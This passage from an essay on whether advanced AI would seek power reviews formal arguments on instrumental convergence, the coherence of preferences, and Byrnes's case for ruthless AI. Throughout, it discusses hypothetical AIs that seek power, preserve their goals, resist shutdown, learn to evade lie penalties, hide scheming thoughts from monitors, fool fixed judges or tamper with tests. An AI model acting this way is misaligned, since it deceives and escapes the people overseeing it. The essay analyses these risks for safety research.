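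Thorstad also objects to the use of permutations. The agent that gives 3 to off, 2 to red, 1 to green and 0 to blue will go to the switch. It would go to the room instead under 18 of the 24 arrangements of those numbers, but it acts only on the arrangement it has. The others matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them.

Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. We could add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are again 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. But people don't acquire their values by shuffling them, so this count doesn't show that Thorstad was ever likely to become a criminal. He expects the same of an AI that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training, even if neither is perfect.

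Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some permutations are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about training, which the theorems don't model.

### If desires really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the final version of his draft, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires, then asks what we could predict about its choices. He calls the agent Sia and gives it a random utility function over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out.

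His random sample meets three conditions: our expectation of how much Sia likes a world is the same for every world, our uncertainty is symmetrical around that expectation, and learning how much Sia likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes another. A world also includes what Sia did to bring it about, so Sia may care about the act as well as its results. For example, a Sia that wants digits of pi might not want to stop calculating them to repurpose humanity's atoms.

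Gallow counts an option as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from n options is better than 1/n. This is a weak requirement, since a 30 per cent chance is enough when there are four options. He finds that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two single acts, or either of any two complete plans. But he finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

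One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that our uncertainty about each world's value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the act's expected utility is then

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The expected value of an act that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of σ. For an act that gives four worlds an equal chance, the standard deviation is σ/2, because an average of several random numbers tends to fall near the middle. An option near the middle is seldom the worst or the best. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia's probabilities of choosing each one are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. These differences arise even if Sia doesn't dislike risk.

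Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose that it will soon choose between tea and coffee, and that it could first replace its desires with ones that favour coffee. It could then end up with any of three results: tea with its old desires, coffee with its old desires, or coffee with the new ones. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so if we draw their values independently from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

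The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days and ends as soon as Sia takes one. If Sia's favourite is equally likely to fall on any day, there is a nine in ten chance that Sia turns down the first prize. The game has the same structure as the corridor example, with one outcome available now and nine later.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or a better mind as such. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. It might face fewer choices in a future without humans, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. A plan to exterminate humanity could leave a lot to chance, because its success might depend on how people responded.

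Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to separate later choices from survival. Sia can take a safe option, which guarantees its survival but ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, Sia is much more likely to begin by pulling the trigger, because most of its possible plans begin that way. The case is artificial, since staying alive normally brings more choices. But it shows that the bias Gallow describes comes from the possibility of later choices, and an agent may have to risk its life to get them.

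### An objection about better tools

A reader of Gallow's draft argued that most random agents would acquire technology and resources early, because these would give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. There may be more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. He was confident only that, given any two particular plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The reader answered that comparing individual plans misses the point, because nearly all of the best plans might begin by improving technology even if a particular plan that does so is equally likely to be better or worse than a particular plan that doesn't.

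The reader then suggested a case in which better technology makes each action more effective without adding any new ones. The result here depends heavily on Gallow's assumption of independence. Suppose an agent can walk to a spot one, two or three metres away, or drive to a town 10, 20 or 30 kilometres away. If how much it values each place is independent of how much it values the others, it will drive only half the time. But most goals we can think of treat similar places similarly. If the agent values the three nearby spots equally, it really has one option on foot and three by car, and it will drive with probability 3/4.

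So Gallow's way of drawing desires removes an advantage that power often has in practice, that of letting an agent reach results that differ in ways it cares about. The same point helped answer the Dreamland example, where twelve kinds of sheep-counting may be worth no more than one.

### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney tries to use weaker assumptions. His agent, which he calls a random agent, gives each final outcome a utility and maximises expected utility, choosing at random when options tie. He draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not make the function any more or less likely, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must almost surely prefer some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

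He measures power by what an agent could bring about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and every position an agent might be in gives it a set of lotteries to choose from. He defines power in several ways, including:

- *Inclusion*: position A gives more power than position B if A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more.
- *Interiority*: A gives more power than B if all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, so that from any of them A lets the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other.

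Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that a random agent is more likely to choose a position with more power by inclusion, though it isn't certain to. Suppose B offers a coin toss between tea and coffee, while A offers the same coin toss or tea for certain. An agent that prefers tea chooses A. One that prefers coffee takes the coin toss in either position, so it chooses A half the time. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent chooses A with probability 3/4.

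His Proposition 2 is that, with probability 1, a random agent will choose a position that has more power by interiority. Suppose position B gives tea, coffee and water a one-in-three chance each. Position A lets the agent raise the chance of whichever drink it likes to one in two, leaving one in four for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the three drinks does better with A, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money, energy or computing power might work like this for an AI if they improved its chances of achieving whatever goal it had.

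Tarsney admits that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy either definition, because most actions close off something. He therefore tries a looser one, *permuted inclusion*, under which A gives more power than B if A's set of lotteries includes B's after we relabel the outcomes. This is close to Turner and colleagues' idea of "more options". But Proposition 3 shows that it guarantees less, because a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, but not necessarily more likely.

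Suppose an agent must choose between options A and B. B gives tea a chance of 1/2, coffee 1/3 and water 1/6. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives tea a chance of 1/3 and coffee 1/2, and the second gives tea 1/6 and coffee 2/3. Water has a chance of 1/6 in both. If we swap the labels "tea" and "coffee", B's lottery becomes A's first lottery, so A counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers tea to coffee will choose B, and one that prefers coffee will choose A. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent is no more likely to choose A than B. A's second lottery offers more coffee, which doesn't help an agent that wants tea. However, Tarsney proves that A has an advantage if B's relabelled lotteries lie strictly inside A's set.

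### Why no measure of power ranks every choice

Tarsney proves that no measure can score every position in a way that predicts agents will tend to choose the higher-scoring ones, unless we know more about how agents get their goals.

His proof uses two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In Veto, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. In Boost, it can raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. One kind of agent is easy to please: it gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the remaining one 0. Another kind is hard to please, and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Their best expected utilities are:

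| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers Veto because it wants to avoid one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers Boost because it wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Most random agents will therefore choose Veto if nearly all are easy to please, and Boost if nearly all are hard to please. Neither possibility favours any particular outcome over the others, so both are compatible with Tarsney's conditions. Any ranking of the two positions by power would therefore give the wrong prediction in one of these cases.

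An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose both agents are in Boost and could try to seize absolute power, with a utility of 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. The hard-to-please agent will try if its chance of success is above 1/2, and the easy-to-please one if it is above 5/6, so both will try if it is 9/10.

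But if the easy-to-please agent is in Veto, it already expects a utility of 1 and has no reason to take the risk. Tarsney notes that absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks the theorems would be relatively uninformative about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

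One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way to one another, which is the situation people worried about AI have in mind.

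### Why Gallow and Tarsney differ on survival

Tarsney thinks his results partly vindicate the claim that almost any agent would want to survive, whereas Gallow finds no such tendency. Tarsney reasons that an agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so the only lottery left is whatever the world does without it. An agent that survives can get that same lottery by doing nothing, and can usually get others too, so survival gives it more power by inclusion.

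This requires what Tarsney calls "a modicum of idealization", because it assumes that surviving and doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as not existing. Gallow treats these as different worlds, since the agent exists in only one of them, and a random agent might care about existing or not existing for its own sake. Some random agents would prefer not existing to surviving and doing nothing. Destruction then offers them an outcome that survival doesn't, and inclusion fails.

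The choice of assumption doesn't always make a large difference. Suppose a surviving agent could do nothing, paint the wall or plant a tree, and we draw the utility of each outcome independently from the same distribution. On Tarsney's idealisation, doing nothing and not existing are the same outcome, so there are three outcomes. The agent chooses survival if its favourite is the wall or the tree, and tosses a coin if its favourite is doing nothing, so it survives with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. On Gallow's approach, doing nothing and not existing are different outcomes, so three of the four outcomes involve survival and the probability is 3/4.

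Both figures favour survival, because here survival brings choices. Gallow and Tarsney differ in cases like Russian roulette, where the risky option brings more possible choices than the safe one. Gallow's method favours pulling the trigger. If the game has a last round, Tarsney's definitions don't rank the two options, because neither offers everything that the other does. So Tarsney can explain why being alive is usually a better position than being dead, but not how much an agent would risk its life to gain other things.

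### Where the goals come from

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all begin by treating every outcome alike. Turner and colleagues count every permutation equally, Gallow assigns every world the same expected satisfaction, and Tarsney makes every relabelling of a utility function equally likely. These assumptions represent ignorance about an AI's goals rather than how anyone builds an AI, and Tarsney stresses that he has given no argument that real AIs will have goals "close to randomly generated".

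He nevertheless thinks the results could matter for safety. If agents tend to seek power by default, developers would have to train that tendency out of them, and might struggle to be confident before deployment that they had succeeded. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be more than enough to worry about. It would be more useful to know the chance that the agent would seek power when it was likely to fail and failure would leave it much worse off, but nobody can calculate that without a well-supported account of where its goals come from.

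Tarsney also leaves open what happens if an agent has an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a fondness for power, so some bias towards power might remain. But developers can try to train a system to dislike seeking power, and we can't work out how often they succeed from a symmetrical distribution over possible preferences.

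In the corridor example, suppose training makes "off" the favourite outcome of 99 agents in 100 and leaves the last agent's utilities random. The chance that a randomly chosen agent will pick the room is then 1/100 × 3/4, or less than one per cent. Adding a thousand more colours to the room can't raise it above one per cent. If training instead gives 99 agents in 100 a strong desire to see the wall painted, nearly all of them will avoid the switch, even if there is only one colour of paint.

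## Must a highly capable AI be an optimiser, or have wants at all?

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney begin with an agent that already has a reward or utility function. Supporters of the older coherence argument think that a sufficiently capable AI would end up with a utility function however people built it. If its preferences were inconsistent, someone could offer it a series of trades through which it lost something it valued and gained nothing. They reason that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would have the consistent preferences of an agent that maximises expected utility.

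### The professor and the dean

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 who might get any of three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because he would give up $500 for a higher rank. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up, even for two ranks. He starts with A and bribes the dean with $20 to swap it for C. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He has paid $60 to end up where he started, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

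If the professor knew which offers were coming, he would pay for C and then refuse B. He would see that taking B would lead him to swap it for A, and he prefers C to A.

But Gustafsson shows that the dean can still get his money by making different offers. First he offers to let the professor keep A for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean offers him B. If he refuses that too, he can choose between A and C at no charge. The professor knows that he would choose C at the end, so he would accept B at the second step, because he prefers B to C. At the start, he is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays $20 to keep a contract that he could have kept for nothing.

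Circular preferences are only one way to be inconsistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions. (An option here can be a gamble as well as a sure thing.)

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
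- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would swap Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of X were high enough, but not if that chance were low enough.

Supporters of the coherence argument believe that violating these conditions exposes an agent to a sure loss. Philosophers call schemes like the dean's "money pumps". Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps for the first three conditions, but only something close to one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, which is odd but not a sure loss.

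### Losses that nobody inflicts

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that an advanced AI would make itself immune to every money pump. A company board can have circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, three members might vote on options X, Y and Z, two at a time. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, so presumably either the danger of being money-pumped is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

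Like Bostrom, Bales thinks inconsistency does an agent no harm unless somebody exploits it, and removing it takes effort. He adds that anyone who wants to cheat an AI could also lie to it or threaten it, and consistency would not protect it against either. Full consistency may even be impossible, because comparing every action across every possible state of the world can take more computation than any machine could do.

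Bales therefore expects development to push AIs only part of the way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they often face or where others might exploit them. Those situations could include most of their dealings with humans, so his conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds.

### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023). He finds that none of the theorems cited for the coherence argument shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed their four conditions and proved nothing about losses. Other results do concern sure losses, but they restrict how confident an agent can be in its beliefs, not what it can prefer. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are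 already complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. It probably wouldn't, so you have what he calls a preferential gap. An agent that maximises expected utility can't have such a gap, because it assigns each option a number, and if the two numbers were equal, the extra dollar would decide the choice.

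A trader might try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar. He offers you the album for both, and since you don't like it any less, you might accept. Then he offers you the egg alone in exchange for the album. If you accept that too, you have lost a dollar.

Thornley points out that you can prevent this by never choosing something worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg on its own and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, since you never preferred the egg to the album.

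He proves that the rule works for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. The rule could force such an agent to act against its preferences only if everything still on offer were worse than something it had turned down. The agent would have foreseen this and not turned that option down.

Gustafsson bases his money pumps on the principle that only the options still available should guide a choice. Thornley's rule violates this principle, because you refuse the egg because of a dollar you can no longer have. Gustafsson also argues that people who try to escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. But his arguments are about what rationality requires, and Thornley wants to know what advanced AIs will do. Engineers could give an AI this rule whether or not philosophers thought it rational.

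Another reply is that the rule makes the gap in your preferences hard to see from outside. Once you swap the egg and the dollar for the album, you behave as if you valued the album at least as much. So incomplete preferences may matter more to the theory than to the AI's behaviour.

A commenter on Thornley's article objected to its title and offered a small theorem showing that an agent immune to money pumps can't have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem, but noted that avoiding circular preferences requires much less than maximising expected utility. They agreed that coherence alone can't show that AI is dangerous. We also need a reason to think that the AI will have goals.

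### A utility function for twitching

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar point in 2018. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it actually does above everything else it might have done. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. The professor could also be a maximiser if he thinks it is worth $60 to hold contract C at ten o'clock, B at eleven and A at noon.

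If all we know about an AI is that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that coherence pushes agents towards having goals.

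Training is one possible link between capability and goals. When developers train an AI by trial and error, they usually grade it on results, such as whether its computer program runs. A system that only twitched or wasted its time trading in circles would get poor grades, so training would weed it out, even though it maximises a utility function.

This is a good reply, but it adds a premise. The original argument was meant to apply to any highly capable AI, while this version applies only to AIs whose training makes them care about outcomes. Even good test scores don't show that a system cares about what happens after the test. The conclusion therefore still holds for some AIs despite Shah's objection, but the reason is now how people build them.

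### Where impressive results come from

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives a reason in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026) to expect AIs that care about outcomes. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He agrees with a fictional optimist that it would be strange to expect a random object, such as a clod of earth, to be ruthless. But a clod of earth can't run an innovative company for years or invent a new branch of science. An AI that picked its actions at random would have practically no chance of doing these things, so something must explain how an AI that can do them finds the actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic.

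A consequentialist AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will bring about the future it prefers. This sense of "consequentialist" is unrelated to the ethical theory. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms both work roughly this way, and Byrnes calls them "ruthless-ifiers". If the objective is a human's happiness, the AI maximises the probability that he is happy, perhaps by drugging him. If its designers penalise lying, the AI learns to avoid getting caught.

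The other explanation is imitative learning, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled human would do and then have it act on those predictions. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way. He doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default, because the humans they imitate mostly aren't.

But he doesn't think that imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. So he thinks either language models will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will, or somebody will make them superintelligent by making them fully consequentialist. In both cases he expects a ruthless AI, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent it.

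Several readers asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two explanations. One suggested letting a humanlike AI think for a very long time and training it on its best conclusions, or connecting many language models with ordinary software. Byrnes replied that an AI trained on its own conclusions would also learn its mistakes and build on them. He thinks connected language models would cope badly, because they would have to read entire new sciences from notes without having trained on them. He added that if any other approach looked capable of reaching superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That may be a fair guess about current research, but it doesn't show that every possible superintelligence must use one of his two methods.

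### Is a good planner ruthless by default?

Consequentialist thinking and kindness can go together in one mind. Humans plan ahead and pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of them care about somebody. In an example from Byrnes, Alice, a retired nurse, is alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter, and nobody will ever find out how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90 per cent of people in her position would comfort the daughter. He attributes this kindness to evolved social instincts and thinks AI could probably have something similar, but nobody yet knows how to build it. He uses "ruthless by default" to mean ruthless unless somebody solves that problem.

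One commenter thought the pressures that made humans decent could work on AI too. People are good at spotting false friends, so someone who only pretends to care will probably end up with fewer friends. Developers can also watch an AI much more closely than friends watch one another.

Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy anything that works for a kind one, including kindness, for as long as doing so serves its goals. He also doesn't think pretending is difficult, since people can talk about a television character and then about the actor without getting confused. If developers learned to read an AI's thoughts and found it scheming, they still wouldn't know how to train one that didn't scheme. Using what they found to correct it might only teach it to hide its thoughts.

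This shows that a ruthless agent could do as well in training as a kind one, but not that training would be more likely to produce the ruthless agent, although Byrnes thinks it would. If training rewards both equally, much depends on what the system was like at the start, and one that starts by imitating decent people is already closer to being decent. So we need to know whether that advantage could last as the system becomes superintelligent.

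### The closed box

Humans invented writing without anyone to copy it from, so a commenter argued that a perfect imitation of humans would also invent such things, and that a system that couldn't would be a bad imitation.

Byrnes distinguishes what a person knows from how a person learns. A language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how the person changes during that month. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand category theory students would learn the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet.

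The commenter wondered whether good notes could make up for this. Byrnes thinks not. He imagines people from a century before linear algebra who each work for one hour, leave notes for the next person and never return. He doubts that they would ever invent linear algebra, because getting used to so many new concepts takes more than an hour, however good the notes are.

Byrnes then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have invented new sciences and technologies, as humanity did between 30,000 BC and today, and thinks this impossible for language models as we know them. If he is wrong, he says, the models must be learning continually from their own ideas, and mistakes would pile up unless they had a reliable way to test which ideas are worth keeping. Learning from such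 a test would increasingly turn the models into whatever it rewards, and the influence of the human text they began with would fade.

For illustration, suppose the models start with one library of human writing and produce another equally large library every century. After 99 centuries, human writing would make up one per cent of everything they had learned from.

A more optimistic commenter suggested continuing to train the models' character throughout. If 5 per cent of every round of training went into this, the share would not shrink however long the box stayed shut. The models could also check new ideas against their existing values, as people do.

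Byrnes objects that character training works because the models have learned from human text that people who call themselves honest usually are. If everyone who promised to be honest had gone on to lie, the same training would produce liars. He expects character training to lose its effect as the models move further from human text. Developers could use a separate judge that never changes, but the models might learn to fool it.

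He is probably right that the box needs some test of which ideas are good. But a test for valid proofs or working machines doesn't reward models for wanting power, and scientists can spend their lives passing such tests without losing their other values. The danger is that tampering with a test may be easier than passing it honestly, and models that spent centuries under pressure to pass would have many chances to discover this.

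Byrnes's view of language models is also open to evidence. One commenter noted that companies now train them with more and more reinforcement learning, so their abilities may depend less on imitation than he thinks. Byrnes replied that most of a model's abilities might still come from imitation even after a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the amount of computing power used isn't what matters. But he said he would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI using only reinforcement learning, with no imitation, and it still wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning stopped being readable in any language and the model stayed decent.

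### Dangerous plans and the AI that chooses them

Some people think we can predict danger without knowing how an AI thinks. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, asked readers in 2023 to imagine picking a random plan from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, so he thought the danger came from the task rather than the mind performing it.

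Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, disputed this in January 2026. He thinks people often confuse instrumental convergence with the claim that most plans that achieve a very difficult goal involve dangerous behaviour. He calls this second claim success-conditioned convergence.

We check instrumental convergence by looking across different goals, and success-conditioned convergence by looking across the plans that would achieve a single goal. Turner argues that both depend on how the AI chooses, not only on which plans are possible.

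Suppose that 1,000 plans would produce the copied brain and 990 of them would kill everyone. An AI that picked a plan at random would choose a deadly one 99 per cent of the time, but an AI that recognised the deadly plans and refused to use them would never choose one from the same list.

Refusing deadly plans may lower an AI's chance of success. If the best deadly plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe one 60 per cent, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance by 30 percentage points. Turner calls this reduction the alignment tax. The world determines the size of the tax, but the AI determines whether to accept it by choosing the safe plan. If no safe plan exists, any AI that succeeds will do harm, however it thinks.

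A critic compared deadly plans to the arrangements of gas molecules in two connected containers. If you close the door between the containers, you will practically never trap more than 55 per cent of the molecules on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could track every molecule and move the door at the right moments, but counting arrangements still explains well why you will fail. By this analogy, counting plans might explain equally well why an ambitious AI would kill us.

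The comparison holds only if the AI is as unaware of the danger as you are of the molecules. An AI able to plan such a project could probably foresee many of the deaths its plan would cause, and could reject the plan if it cared about them. It might still miss some side effects, and then the number of deadly plans would matter a great deal.

Byrnes's two kinds of AI would also choose plans from the list differently. An imitator starts with plans that humans might propose, whereas a consequentialist searches far more widely and keeps whatever scores best. Turner allows that it could be reasonable to conjecture that training an AI hard for success will make it choose dangerous plans, but this is a conjecture about what training does to the AI.

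### Services and simulators

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that superintelligence might arrive as a large collection of AI services instead of a single agent. One service might translate documents, another design computer chips, and others develop new services. Each would do a limited task and stop. Together they could do anything we might want from a superintelligence, though none would have long-term plans of its own. A route planner such as Google Maps already works like this. It searches many possible routes for a good one, but has no goal that would lead it to stop you from closing the app.

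However, a collection of services may behave like an agent even if no single service does. If one service studies a market, another plans purchases and a third places the orders, the whole system pursues profit. Some philosophers, including Christian List, similarly count companies and states as agents in their own right. Drexler's proposal would therefore need people to control how the services are combined, as well as limits on what each one does.

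Language models suggest another way a very capable system might lack wants. In 2022 a writer known as janus described them as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar idea in 2023, treating a chatbot's replies as role play. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If you ask for the final answer several times from the same point in the game, you may get a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier replies, so the chatbot seems never to have settled on one.

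If a model only plays characters, it may have no more wants of its own than a theatre does. But a character can still do harm if the model can send emails or move money, and a model that plays a villain for long enough is as dangerous as one that has a villain's motives. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have motives of their own that are more stable than those of the characters they play.

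### What it is to want something

On a functional view, to want something is to be in an inner state that combines with beliefs to guide action. If I want tea and believe there is some in the kitchen, I go to the kitchen, and if I learn that the tea is in the office, I go there instead. An AI wants tea delivered if some state inside it combines with its beliefs in the same way.

Interpretationists look at the pattern of behaviour instead. For Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosopher to hold such a view, a system wants something if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that wants it. He gives the example of a chess program designer who says that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This describes the program's play well, although nothing in the program explicitly represents such a rule. An interpretationist can accept the remark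 as literally true, but on a functional view we would first have to find a state inside the program that played the role of that belief.

Our view of what wanting is affects how we would check an AI for dangerous wants. If wanting requires a particular kind of inner state, developers might be able to find that state before release, or avoid creating it. If wanting is a pattern of behaviour, they have to watch what the system does in many situations.

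On either view, a want can be brief or lasting. If a chatbot plays a car salesman for ten minutes, we may best predict its replies by assuming that it wants to sell a car. Once the user asks for a poem instead, that assumption no longer helps us predict them. Such a want gives the system little reason to prepare for next year. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply only to an AI whose wants persist as its circumstances change and concern the world outside the conversation.

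### An AI that only explains

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building a very capable AI without such wants, which they call Scientist AI. One of its two main parts would develop theories to explain what we observe and estimate how likely each theory is to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions and report how likely each answer is to be true. An ordinary language model might instead answer as a confident person would, or in a way that pleases the user. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to pursue the idea.

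A commenter on Byrnes's article suggested a related method. Developers could train an agent in the usual way, then throw away the part that chooses actions and keep its model of the world. They could use the model to check in advance whether a plan would, for instance, kill 200 million people.

Byrnes doubts that people could read an AI's plans. He imagines a model with ten million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand concepts. Somebody would have to work out which plans involve mass death. The model would also have to keep learning. If it changed five times a second, as he estimates a person's mental model does, people would have to keep stopping it to inspect the changes, while a competitor ran 100,000 such systems at full speed.

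Scientist AI would avoid part of this problem if it answered questions in terms people could understand. Its users would still need to know that the answers were honest and accurate, including answers about things no human had ever seen.

### From prediction to action

Even a perfectly honest predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. Suppose somebody wants to make as much money as possible. He could write a short program that repeats three steps:

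1. Ask the predictor to list some possible actions.
2. Ask how much money each of them would probably make.
3. Carry out the one with the highest figure.

Together, the predictor and the short program behave like a consequentialist AI, though neither wants money by itself. On an interpretationist view, the combined system wants money, because assuming that it does predicts its behaviour. It probably wants money on a functional view too, since the instruction to pick the highest figure combines with the predictor's beliefs to produce action.

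The step from prediction to action is even shorter for a language model. Byrnes notes that when people predict what somebody will say, they expect to hear certain sounds, but to say it themselves they have to send commands to their larynx. A language model can simply output the word it predicts. If it predicts what a skilled trader would type and somebody connects it to a trading account, its predictions will place trades.

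A human could read the predictor's advice and decide whether to follow it. This is a safeguard as long as the human understands the advice. If he follows it blindly because it always makes money, he is only carrying out the system's plans.

Byrnes expects enormous demand for AIs that act without supervision. He estimates that Jeff Bezos earned $250 billion, so a hundred AIs as good at business could in principle earn $25 trillion over the next twenty years. Another commenter replied that customers won't buy unsafe AI, and that companies will learn to make it behave as they improve it. Customer pressure gives companies more reason to fix faults that customers notice than faults that appear only when an AI is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving.

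Bengio and his colleagues accept that others may go on building agents, and suggest using Scientist AI to guard against them. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and would block the action if that probability was too high. It could do this without wanting anything. But it would have to foresee harm well enough to catch an agent that might be trying to hide it, and the people running the agent would have to leave Scientist AI switched on.

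## Could an AI have alien goals that do not compete with ours?

An AI with lasting goals might still leave us alone if it could achieve them without taking anything we need. A very strange mind might seem especially likely to do so. People fight over land, food and status, and an AI that cared about none of these might seem to have no reason to fight us.

### Strange goals and competing goals

Whether humans could understand an AI's goal doesn't determine whether the goal requires things that humans depend on. Gallow mentions AIs that want to dance the Macarena, put the Nike symbol on the face of the Moon, or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. All three goals are easy to understand. Dancing takes a little floor space and the Nike symbol would change how the Moon looks, but reshaping the Earth would kill everyone.

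Gallow also allows for a goal "too cognitively alien to be described in English". Suppose an AI cares about certain patterns of electric charge, and the rule that separates good patterns from bad ones would fill a thousand books that no human could follow. If the AI wants only one good pattern on one chip, it needs very few resources. But if it wants as many good patterns as possible, it has a use for every chip in the world and for the material to make more, so we can see that it is dangerous without understanding the patterns.

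Whether an alien goal competes with ours depends on how many resources it takes, how long the AI pursues it and whether more resources always help. It also depends on whether people could get in the way, because an AI that needs very little may still have reason to get rid of anyone who could take it away. A goal is less likely to compete with ours if the AI can achieve it completely, if it ends soon or concerns one small place, if it is about the AI's own internal states, or if it is about how the AI acts rather than what results. None of these features guarantees that it won't.

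### Goals that an AI can achieve completely

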